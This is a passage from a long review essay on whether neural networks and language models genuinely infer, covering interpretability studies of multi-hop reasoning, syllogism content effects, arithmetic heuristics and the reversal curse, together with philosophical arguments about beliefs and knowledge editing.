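The last row comes close to contrasting inference with association. If "dog" is always A and "lamp" is always B, a network can solve every training problem by memorizing each token's role. Networks trained on such data were almost always right on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that "dog" was always B. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks failed because what they had learned about each token now led to the wrong answer. With larger vocabularies, they passed the reversed test even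 after training with fixed roles, perhaps because memorizing thousands of roles is harder than learning the rule.

With much more training, networks with small vocabularies also developed high flip rates, long after they had become accurate. This change was not visible in their answers.

Li and Webb found that sharing weights across positions, as transformers do, matters less than the training data. Transformers with separate feed-forward weights for each position still reached a flip rate of 100%. So did a plain feedforward network with no attention, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. On Aizawa's question of where general rules come from, these experiments suggest that networks develop them when the training data are too varied for special rules to work well.

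This is only a partial answer to Marcus. The plain network's training data contained 5 million problems and 10,000 tokens, so each token appeared in about 2,000 problems. The network learned to apply a rule to new combinations of familiar tokens, which doesn't show that it could apply the rule to a token it had never encountered. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B, and used a different method to apply the rule once they had identified it.

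### Logic problems and believable conclusions

Researchers have also looked for similar mechanisms in logic problems, which are very different from patterns of arbitrary words. Suppose a model is given the rules "A implies B" and "C implies D", along with the facts that A is true and C is false, and has to determine whether B is true. It needs to find the rule about B, look up A and report the result. *A Implies B* (2024) studies a propositional logic problem in models with up to 27 billion parameters. It describes a search for circuits, which are sets of attention heads and other components along with the paths that carry information between them, and an attempt to identify the distinct role of each set.

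Other researchers have studied syllogisms, such as "All roses are flowers; all flowers need water; so all roses need water." The middle term, "flowers", links the premises but does not appear in the conclusion. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a three-stage circuit, reported in 2025, that suppresses the middle term and uses "mover" heads to pass on information. Other heads encode beliefs about the world and interfere with this circuit. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises similar work by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content, but that these mechanisms are entangled with knowledge of the world.

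Both people and language models tend to judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. This can lead them to accept an invalid argument with a true conclusion, such as "All flowers need water; all roses need water; so all roses are flowers." Replacing "roses" with "cows" shows that the argument is invalid, because the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false.

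*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) traces this effect to two directions in a model's activations, one for whether an argument is valid and one for whether a statement is plausible. The two directions are similar, and their degree of similarity predicts the size of the content effect. Changing the activations along either direction also affects the model's judgements about the other property. The paper suggests that this happens because most valid arguments in written text also have true premises, so models get little practice in telling validity from plausibility. If so, this resembles what happened in Li and Webb's networks when each token always had the same role, since in both cases the network did not fully separate two things that nearly always went together in training.

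Models that write out their reasoning before answering show smaller content effects, even though their directions for validity and plausibility are also similar. Changing the notation can help too. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that writing logic problems in formal notation can reduce the bias. The competition for which these systems competed penalised content effects heavily:

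score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with 90% accuracy scores 90 if belief has no influence on its judgements, but only about 32 if its content effect is 5. Some entrants had a separate program make the judgement instead of the language model. The UFAL-CUNI system, for example, uses a language model to translate each syllogism into logical formulas, then a theorem prover to decide whether the argument is valid. This is good engineering, but its results provide little evidence about whether the language model can draw inferences from an argument's form.

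### Arithmetic by partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", even though arithmetic should especially favour a general process, since the method children learn for addition works for numbers of any size. In this account, individual neurons respond to partial patterns, such as a result in a certain range or with certain digits, and raise the probability of every answer that fits. For 23 + 35, one neuron might favour answers in the fifties and another answers that end in 8, so that together they favour 58 although neither computes the sum.

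Carrying is a harder test because the correct digit in one column can depend on columns far to its right. A model that writes its answer from left to right must account for a carry before writing the digits in the columns that produce it. For example, 247 + 352 = 599 and 247 + 353 = 600 have different first digits only because of the last column. A model that looks just one column ahead computes 4 + 5 = 9 in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to start with 5 or 6. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models look only a short distance ahead for carries. It proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it with some error.

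Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether a more recent model, Olmo-3-7B, uses an internal representation of the carry. Probes could read carries from its activations. Dalton then chose pairs of sums in which changing one carry should alter a single digit of the answer, and tried to produce exactly that change by intervening on the activations. Swapping a learned part of the activation between the two sums gave the predicted answer in one of 64 cases before reinforcement learning and in eight of 64 afterwards. Copying whole activations at a chosen layer never did. The model may not use carries in this form, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, and these results don't show which.

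Reinforcement learning improved the model's written reasoning. Dalton had versions of Olmo from different stages of training continue from one another's written reasoning, and all of them were more accurate when it came from the version that had gone through reinforcement learning. If the model writes down a carry, it can read it from the text in later steps, much as Bechtel's network read the previous lines of a proof. The written method can be general even if the model calculates each line using a collection of special cases.

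### Words in roles inside a larger model

Both the narrow and the general findings concern particular steps, not whether a model represents its premises in a form that a general step could use. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained networks represent structure as a sum of items, each multiplied by its role, as co-author Smolensky had proposed in 1990.

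Their largest experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI whose weights are public. For tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms and short pieces of code, they fitted a formula of Smolensky's kind to the model's activations. They then replaced the activations for the whole problem, at every layer, with the formula's values. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

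The formula also allowed precise edits. When the model received −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed a word's role. When the model received "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model continued as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

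To check that the model combines items and roles systematically, they left some combinations out when fitting the formula and tested whether it could predict them. It did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic. The arithmetic results need not conflict with Dalton's, because McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers in the problem, while Dalton tried to change an intermediate result. A model can represent its premises in a general format and still use many narrow steps to reach a conclusion from them.

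A general format does not guarantee that a model can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of their analysis but not out of the model's training. They cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to systematically represent only the combinations it has encountered. Wu and colleagues' network passed the harder test of handling new combinations, but only on a small artificial task.

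### Implementing symbols or approximating them

On one reading, the new evidence shows that training has produced a network that implements a classical machine, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma allows. Wu and colleagues' transformer stores values and looks them up by name, and the heads in Llama3-70B replace words with variables and later convert them back. Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating the long-standing claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind. The results also count against the claim that those symbols must be innate.

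On the other reading, networks only approximate symbols. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish the problem a system solves from the process it uses to solve it. Logic may correctly describe the problem even if nothing in the process follows logical rules exactly. They note that networks show these abilities after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code, so it is unsurprising that symbols describe what the networks have learned to do. They argue that people who believe the mind uses symbolic processes now need new evidence, because networks can produce the behaviour once used to support that belief. But Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks produce this behaviour by implementing symbols.

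McCoy and colleagues also favour approximation, though they give symbols a larger role. Their best evidence comes from a separate network trained to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. This network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS-20b's own middle-layer activations and 96% from the fitted formula's values, even though it had been trained on the real activations. The natural explanation is that the activations contain a symbolic structure plus some deviation from it, and the formula removes the deviation.

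Several of the errors described here follow a pattern. Models accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and Wu and colleagues' network fails when the answer is on the first line of a program of unusual length. This pattern fits a system in which general and narrow processes operate side by side better than it fits a classical machine with a few faults. Random errors would do little to distinguish the two readings, since any physical machine makes occasional errors. The patterned errors do not rule out inference, because people also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, and few would deny that people infer.

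## Inferences through an intermediate step in language models

Wu and colleagues' transformer could follow a chain from z to q to b because its input contained every assignment in the chain. By contrast, the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" names neither the state nor its capital. If a language model completes the sentence in two steps, it first concludes that the state is Texas, then uses that conclusion as a premise to infer that the capital is Austin. This would meet the requirement of chaining. But the model could give the same answer if it had learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" because the three words often occur together.

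### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the Texas step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Because single neurons are hard to label, they trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others while the model processed the sentence about Dallas.

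The resulting graph has a path in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" the likely next word. The graph describes the replacement, not Haiku itself, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

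In the most informative test, the researchers first found the features for California by giving Haiku the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer, which is wrong for Dallas but right for California, a state the sentence never mentions. The result also suggests that Haiku's representation of Texas is more than a bare concept like that of salt, which could not be a premise. In this sentence, the representation works as an answer to which state contains Dallas, and after the swap that answer is wrong.

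However, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that bypasses Texas, alongside the two-step path. Haiku's usual answer therefore has at least two causes, and the swap shows only that the path through the state can outweigh the shortcut when researchers intervene on it strongly enough. The swaps that needed a stronger intervention were those in which the new concept was not a US state, so the later step may not work equally well with every kind of input.

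The method has other limits. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. It takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why information moves from one word to another. The way the researchers intervene also guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the model, so they rely most on changes in the model's answers.

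### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many more questions of this kind on newer models from Anthropic. They looked for representations that dispose a model to say a particular word, whether immediately or later. To find them at a given layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activation h there would affect the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

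J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual conversion to words gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Averaging separates a general tendency to say "spider" from the activation's effect in one particular sentence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The list for its middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, the answer for the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of such swaps on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

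Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept of a spider before it has computed the number of legs. The gap is evidence that the concept swap doesn't just insert the answer, which could happen if the direction for "ant" already contained a little of the direction for "6". In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

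Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one intermediate state can support several conclusions. They replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China in all three. This is a small case of generality, because the later steps use whichever country the state represents. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures are hard to interpret, because the method identifies only concepts with single-token names and may miss the representation the model uses for a number.

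Intermediate results also appeared in longer chains of inference. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. Copying activations between runs confirmed that the values mattered at these depths.

Language models can use some information without relying on a verbalizable representation of it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was present in the activations during both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues call processing that doesn't depend on such a representation automatic. Automatic processing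 isn't necessarily association, since a network could also follow a grammatical rule without using these representations.

### Facts that a model knows but cannot combine

These examples show that language models can reason through an unspoken step, but not how often they do so with facts they have learned. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this. It used 45,595 prompts that combined two facts in 52 ways. For each prompt, it tested whether the model internally recalled the connecting item, or "bridge entity" (Texas, in the Dallas sentence), and whether stronger recall made the model use what it knew about that item. Up to 23% of the combination types showed strong evidence of both steps, in more than 80% of prompts. The evidence was generally much stronger for recalling the bridge entity than for using it.

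A model may also answer a question about real people and places without combining any facts, because someone may already have written down the combined fact. For example, it can recall "Austin" from a sentence about Dallas. To avoid this problem, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 married couples and birthplaces. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, to teach the models how to answer them.

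For the other 243 couples, the models had to work out the spouse's birthplace. They had learned the individual facts and did well when they could write out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Even the probability that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 assigned to the correct city was about the same as for a city chosen at random from the answers.

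The models did better in three other conditions:

- *The facts shared a training document.* Accuracy rose above zero, though this may not involve inference. If Russ and Showing always appear in the same document, the model can learn to go directly from one to the other, as Balesni and colleagues point out. That would be an association.
- *The facts were in the prompt.* The model then does not have to retrieve anything from its weights, and its attention heads can read both facts at once.
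- *The model had learned one of the facts during its original training.* After fine-tuning on statements such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", Llama 3 could sometimes say who created Kevin's favourite language.

The last result is the best evidence of inference, because no text could have connected an invented person with the creator of Python. The model was right about 20% of the time, averaged over 17 sets of such facts. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have scored roughly 65%, so it seems to have missed about two thirds of the conclusions available to it.

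### A network that learned to combine facts very late

Fine-tuning a finished model may do little to make it develop a general way of combining facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle". They trained it on all 40,000 facts and on many of the combined facts that follow from 95% of them, but on no combined facts that used the remaining 5%.

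After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training data, but it answered at most 9.2% of new combinations correctly. After around 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered almost all of the new combinations of facts from the 95%. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

Wang and colleagues followed the change by tracing which states affected the answer. Before the change, the network seems to have linked each question directly to its memorised answer. During the change, the fifth-layer state for the bridge entity began to strongly affect the final prediction, so that the lower layers found the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to find the answer. This evidence suggests that the network went from association to something much closer to inference while its score on the training data stayed nearly perfect.

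Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much each method has to store. In one version of the experiment, the training data contained 273,600 combined facts. Memorising everything means storing 313,600 items. The two-step method stores at most 80,000: the 40,000 single facts, plus a second copy, in the upper layers, of those used in the second step. Training included a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the method that stores less. The network switched sooner when there were more combined facts per single fact.

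The network never learned to combine the other 5% of facts, even after 2 million training steps. It had memorised them just as well as the rest, so it was not applying a rule that covered everything it knew. On comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, the network did generalise to facts it had never used in a comparison. A network can look up two people's ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers, but to find where Barack's wife was born, it must first establish that she is Michelle.

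Long training does not always produce this circuit, though. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network can generalise late without reasoning through such a circuit, and can have the circuit without generalising late. Researchers therefore need to examine a network's internals, not just the timing of its improvement, to tell whether it reasons this way.

### Why the second fact is out of reach

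In an ordinary transformer, information passes through each layer once. If the network identifies Michelle, the bridge entity, in layer 5, it can find her birthplace only if a later layer stores it. Wang and colleagues propose that training puts single facts in the lower layers and copies a fact to the upper layers only if some training example uses it as the second step of an inference. The 5% of facts that never appeared in combinations are therefore stored only in the lower layers, and the network identifies the bridge entity too late to look them up. Balesni and colleagues describe similar findings by Biran and colleagues in existing language models, which often identified the bridge entity but did not use it in later layers.

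Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling where Llama 3 stored its facts. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on who is married to whom and only layers 12 to 24 on where the spouses were born, so that the facts were in the right order. The model still did no better than chance on questions that required combining the two facts. This training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test, but the result suggests that storing facts in the right order is not enough for the model to combine them.

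They suggest another cause. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it receives "Hay" as an input. The internal state that leads it to output "Hay" may not be one its later layers can use to look up Hay's birthplace.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in a network like Wang and colleagues'. When the network recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into a word. The upper layers therefore get no practice in starting from an internal state for Michelle and working out where she was born. The researchers trained the upper layers to do this with single facts presented as internal states, without any combined examples, and substantially improved the network's accuracy on the combinations it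 had always failed.

They also tried a looped network, which runs the input through the same four layers twice. Its state for the bridge entity became similar to its state for that entity when it appears as an input word. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.81, compared with about 0 in the ordinary network (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

| Did training use the first fact in combinations? | Did training use the second fact in combinations? | Ordinary network | Looped network |
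|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | perfect | 100% |
| no | yes | improves late in training | 97% |
| yes | no | near chance | 97% |
| no | no | near chance | 84% |

A Llama-style network with a loop reached only 54% in the hardest condition, and the two kinds of network reached 66% and 62% on facts in ordinary English. The loop solves both problems, so it does not show which explanation is right. It makes every fact available on the second pass, and its shared weights encourage the network to represent an entity the same way as an input and as a result. But together with Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the results suggest that the second fact has to be both late enough in the network and accessible from the kind of state the first step produces.

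In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) criticize transformers more broadly for relying mainly on surface statistics about which words occur together and failing to form globally consistent representations of entities. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network partly supports this. Its states for the same entity at first depended on which fact produced them, so replacing one with another usually made the answer wrong. Later in training such replacements worked, and at about the same time the network became able to answer new combinations. Its representations had become consistent across facts, but its upper layers still could not use them for every second step.

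### Larger models and more training text

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found no sign that the failure disappears with scale in small models, even though a larger model has more layers and can store more copies of each fact. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. In their comparison of sizes, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters recalled 93% or 94% of single facts about people who had never appeared in statements that combined facts, but correctly answered only 1% of the combined questions about them.

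Karmim and colleagues then added combined statements about some of the people to the training text, in nine different formats. Some of these people were left out of the later question-and-answer training, and in the best case the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about them. The added text had already combined facts about these people, so this is weaker evidence of inference than it seems. For people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every format. Accuracy on three-step questions also stayed at that level for everyone. Text that named the friend explicitly did not help on its own. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text taught the model associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

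The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards. Karmim and colleagues argue that model size doesn't matter, citing earlier work that found the gap in models with up to 175 billion parameters and later reports of it in frontier models. Balesni and colleagues found that the gap on questions about real people and places may be shrinking as models grow, but memorised answers could account for some of the improvement. Larger models' training data may also combine facts in more varied ways. The swaps in Claude show that large models take intermediate steps with familiar facts, but those experiments began with questions that the models could already answer.

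No one has shown that scale or ordinary training removes the failure for facts that a model has only learned separately. Looped networks, which change the architecture, have come closest.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can fail at a simpler inference too. Suppose a model learns from many sentences that Russ is married to Hay, always with Russ first. Marriage is symmetric, so Hay is married to Russ, but the model often can't say whom Hay is married to. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. More generally, a model trained only on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to name A when given B.

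Balesni and colleagues cite reports of the reversal curse in models trained on natural text, on large amounts of synthetic text and on invented facts. They allowed for it in their own experiment by always putting the two facts about a couple in logical order when both were in one document. The curse probably arises because training rewards a model for predicting "Hay" after "Russ" but not for predicting "Russ" after "Hay". This fits Phillips and colleagues' description of an association as a one-way link.

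The failure mainly affects facts stored in the weights. If the prompt contains the sentence about Russ, a model can usually answer in either direction, because attention can find the sentence from either name. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues reduced the failure by also training models on text in reverse order. This supplies the missing direction instead of teaching the model to infer one direction from the other. Newer models may also do better on well-known facts because their training text includes those facts in both directions, so a fair test needs invented facts or facts that people nearly always state in one direction.

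In other experiments, models have drawn conclusions that no training example states. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. No single distance identified the city, but a model could afterwards say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. They found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures.

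This finding is compatible with the reversal curse, although the two look like opposites. Training on each distance affects how the model represents the code name, and a representation close to that of Paris would fit all the distances. With that representation, the model can use much of what it has already learned about Paris, as with Python in the Kevin example. Training on a single fact about Russ has no comparable effect on how the model responds to "Hay".

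If this explanation is right, the conclusion follows from the evidence, but the model reaches it mostly during training. The premises change the weights and need never be active together, as in the networks that learned a ranking from neighbouring pairs. This satisfies accord, and answering the later questions about Paris may involve chaining, but the step from the distances to Paris would not be a transition between states.

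### Steps that the model writes down

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the capital, it receives "Texas" as part of its input and can process the word through the whole network, starting from the first layer. It then no longer matters which layer stores the capital of Texas. The state is also now a word, which is the form in which the model learned facts about it. Writing down the intermediate step should therefore help under either proposed cause of the failure, and Balesni and colleagues' models did combine the invented facts when they could write down the spouse's name.

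*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) measured the activity of neurons associated with particular facts. It found that models recalled each of the two facts needed to answer a two-step question less strongly than when asked about that fact alone. Telling the models to think step by step strengthened their recall, but mostly of the first fact.

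Gurnee and colleagues compared reasoning through internal steps with reasoning through written steps in the same model. At each position, they removed the ten most active directions their method had identified, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still did well on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. On school mathematics problems, the removal hurt performance much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working, so written steps can apparently replace some internal ones.

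The chaining requirement makes it important whether a written word or an internal state carries the conclusion forward. When a model reasons in writing, an internal state leads it to produce a word, and that word causes another internal state. The model and its text together form a chain, even if the network could not have completed it alone. Each written step still depends on internal processing, which may be inference or association.

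A model can also write out a step that its answer does not depend on. It may have a shortcut to "Austin" and write "Texas" because explanations usually include such a step. Later positions can also use the activations at earlier ones, so the model can still reach the answer internally while it writes. One test is to change "Texas" to "California" in the written text and leave the question unchanged. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the written step can affect the answer, as the internal state did in Lindsey and colleagues' swap.

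## Whether changing one belief changes what follows from it

Replacing "Texas" with "California" in a model's written reasoning tests whether one answer depends on one premise at that moment. People also change long-held beliefs, and other beliefs change as a result. Someone who learns that a street now has a roof will stop expecting the street to be wet after rain, and may stop taking an umbrella there. The requirement of revision concerns this kind of dependence, which some philosophers treat as part of what makes a state a belief.

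### Beliefs and isolated states

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) contrasts beliefs with the hidden states that help produce them. In experiments by Bela Julesz, people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. If a section of one pattern was shifted sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it. Some state in the visual system must register the shift, but it leads to little except beliefs about depth. Stich calls such states subdoxastic. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

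His clearest example concerns grammar. Suppose the part of a speaker's mind that processes language stores a certain rule, and the speaker believes that if this rule holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule does not combine with the belief. A linguist who believes the rule will probably draw the conclusion.

Stich thinks it better to allow that isolated states can enter into inferences without being beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that only beliefs enter into inferences, and so he counted even the stimulation of the retina as a belief. On Stich's view, a network could make inferences within a narrow range without having any beliefs. The facts language models could recall but not combine are an intermediate case, because a model can state them, as a person can state a belief, but can draw few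 conclusions from them.

Fodor argued in 1983 that anything a person believes may turn out to be evidence for or against anything else, so nobody can say in advance which beliefs bear on a given one. Astronomers, for example, can learn about the Sun's past activity from the carbon in tree rings. A mind therefore cannot revise its beliefs by consulting a fixed list of consequences for each one. But people don't draw every consequence of what they believe. Someone can believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom for them.

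### Seventeen propositions in one set of weights

The example of the keys comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), in which Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that certain networks have no beliefs. They begin with how people ordinarily explain one another. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. People assume that there is a fact about whether his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both led him to this conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption propositional modularity. It treats beliefs as separate states with contents, each of which can cause one conclusion and play no part in another.

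To show how a network could violate this assumption, they trained one, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encode the animal and the other eight encode the property. They trained it by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. It then gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training data.

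The network has 68 weights and a bias for each hidden and output unit, and many of these numbers contribute to every answer. No part of the network stores only the proposition "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a causal role when the network evaluated another one.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions as Network A and a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many places, and none of the differences is a representation of the new proposition, whereas a classical model of memory would have an identifiable part that stores it. They also could not find a common feature, in the terms of connectionist theory, that makes both networks store "dogs have fur".

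They conclude only that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. They take no position on whether it does. Someone certain that people have beliefs could therefore use the same argument to reject such networks as models of the mind.

Comparing the two networks gives only limited evidence of what a proposition adds, because networks that start from different random weights can differ widely even when trained on identical data. It would be better to take one trained network and change it just enough to add the proposition. Network A also makes no inferences like Clouseau's, since it judges one proposition at a time and doesn't use any judgement as a premise for the next.

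### Looking for beliefs in activity

Ramsey and colleagues discuss several replies, including that a belief might be a pattern of activity rather than a set of weights. Each proposition given to Network A, such as "dogs have fur", produces a different combination of values in its four hidden units. They answer that beliefs last, while a pattern of activity disappears as soon as the network receives another input. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they have rarely thought about it.

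One could then identify the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. They object that such dispositions are not separate causes. All of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so none of them can have an effect while another has none.

Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that everyday psychology does not treat beliefs as so sharply separate, and that what makes a state a particular belief depends partly on its relations to other beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that even if connectionism fails to vindicate everyday psychology, it does not follow that everyday psychology is false or that there are no beliefs. Quantum physics also fails to vindicate the ordinary notion of a table, but this does not show that there are no tables. Ramsey and colleagues make the stronger claim that connectionism and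 everyday psychology are incompatible.

The reply that appeals to activity is stronger than Ramsey and colleagues allow, at least for a question about inference. A long-standing belief may be a disposition, but it has to become active before anyone can reason from it. One pattern of activity in a large network can also have several components that researchers can change separately. So Lindsey and colleagues could ask whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through its Texas features or by the shortcut, much as one can ask which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion. This doesn't show that the model's stored knowledge divides into separate beliefs.

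### Editing a single fact

Another reply is that Network A might store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a scheme in their networks would seriously undermine their argument. Methods for editing facts in language models provide some evidence of such a scheme.

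ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes the table of weights W in a feed-forward layer. Suppose that the layer receives the activation k when the model reads the name "Prince", and that an output of v would make the model give a new answer about him. In simplified form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

For any activation x, the edited layer then gives

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk) × (k·x) / (k·k)

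The dot product k·x measures how far x points in the same direction as k. If x equals k, the output is v. If x is at right angles to k, the output stays the same. If the ratio of k·x to k·k is 0.1, the output changes by a tenth as much as it does for k. The full method also accounts for the activations the layer usually receives, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

Such an edit can change every weight in the table and still mainly affect answers about one subject. A fact can therefore have a separate effect without having weights of its own, which Network A's designers thought unlikely. But the edit shows only that researchers can add a fact this way. The model may have stored its original facts differently, and the added fact may not work as a belief.

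### When Prince gains a brother

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing one belief in a language model also changes the beliefs that should follow from it. They made thousands of edits and, for each one, asked about facts that should change with it and some that should not. One edit made a man called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

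| Category | What the test asks about | What a good edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings | add Prince |
| composition with the new object | the professions of Prince's siblings | add Nicholas's profession |
| composition with another subject | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | add Nicholas, because Prince was the founder |
| another name for the subject | the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | add Nicholas |
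| preservation | Prince's other siblings | keep Tyka Nelson |
| specificity | Prince's mother | leave her unchanged |

The results cover only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Across the models, the three editing methods had average accuracies between 38% and 66%. After edits with ROME, GPT-2 correctly answered 27% of the questions about logical generalisation and about 38% of those about each kind of composition. Edits carried over to another name for the same subject with at least 87% accuracy in every setting.

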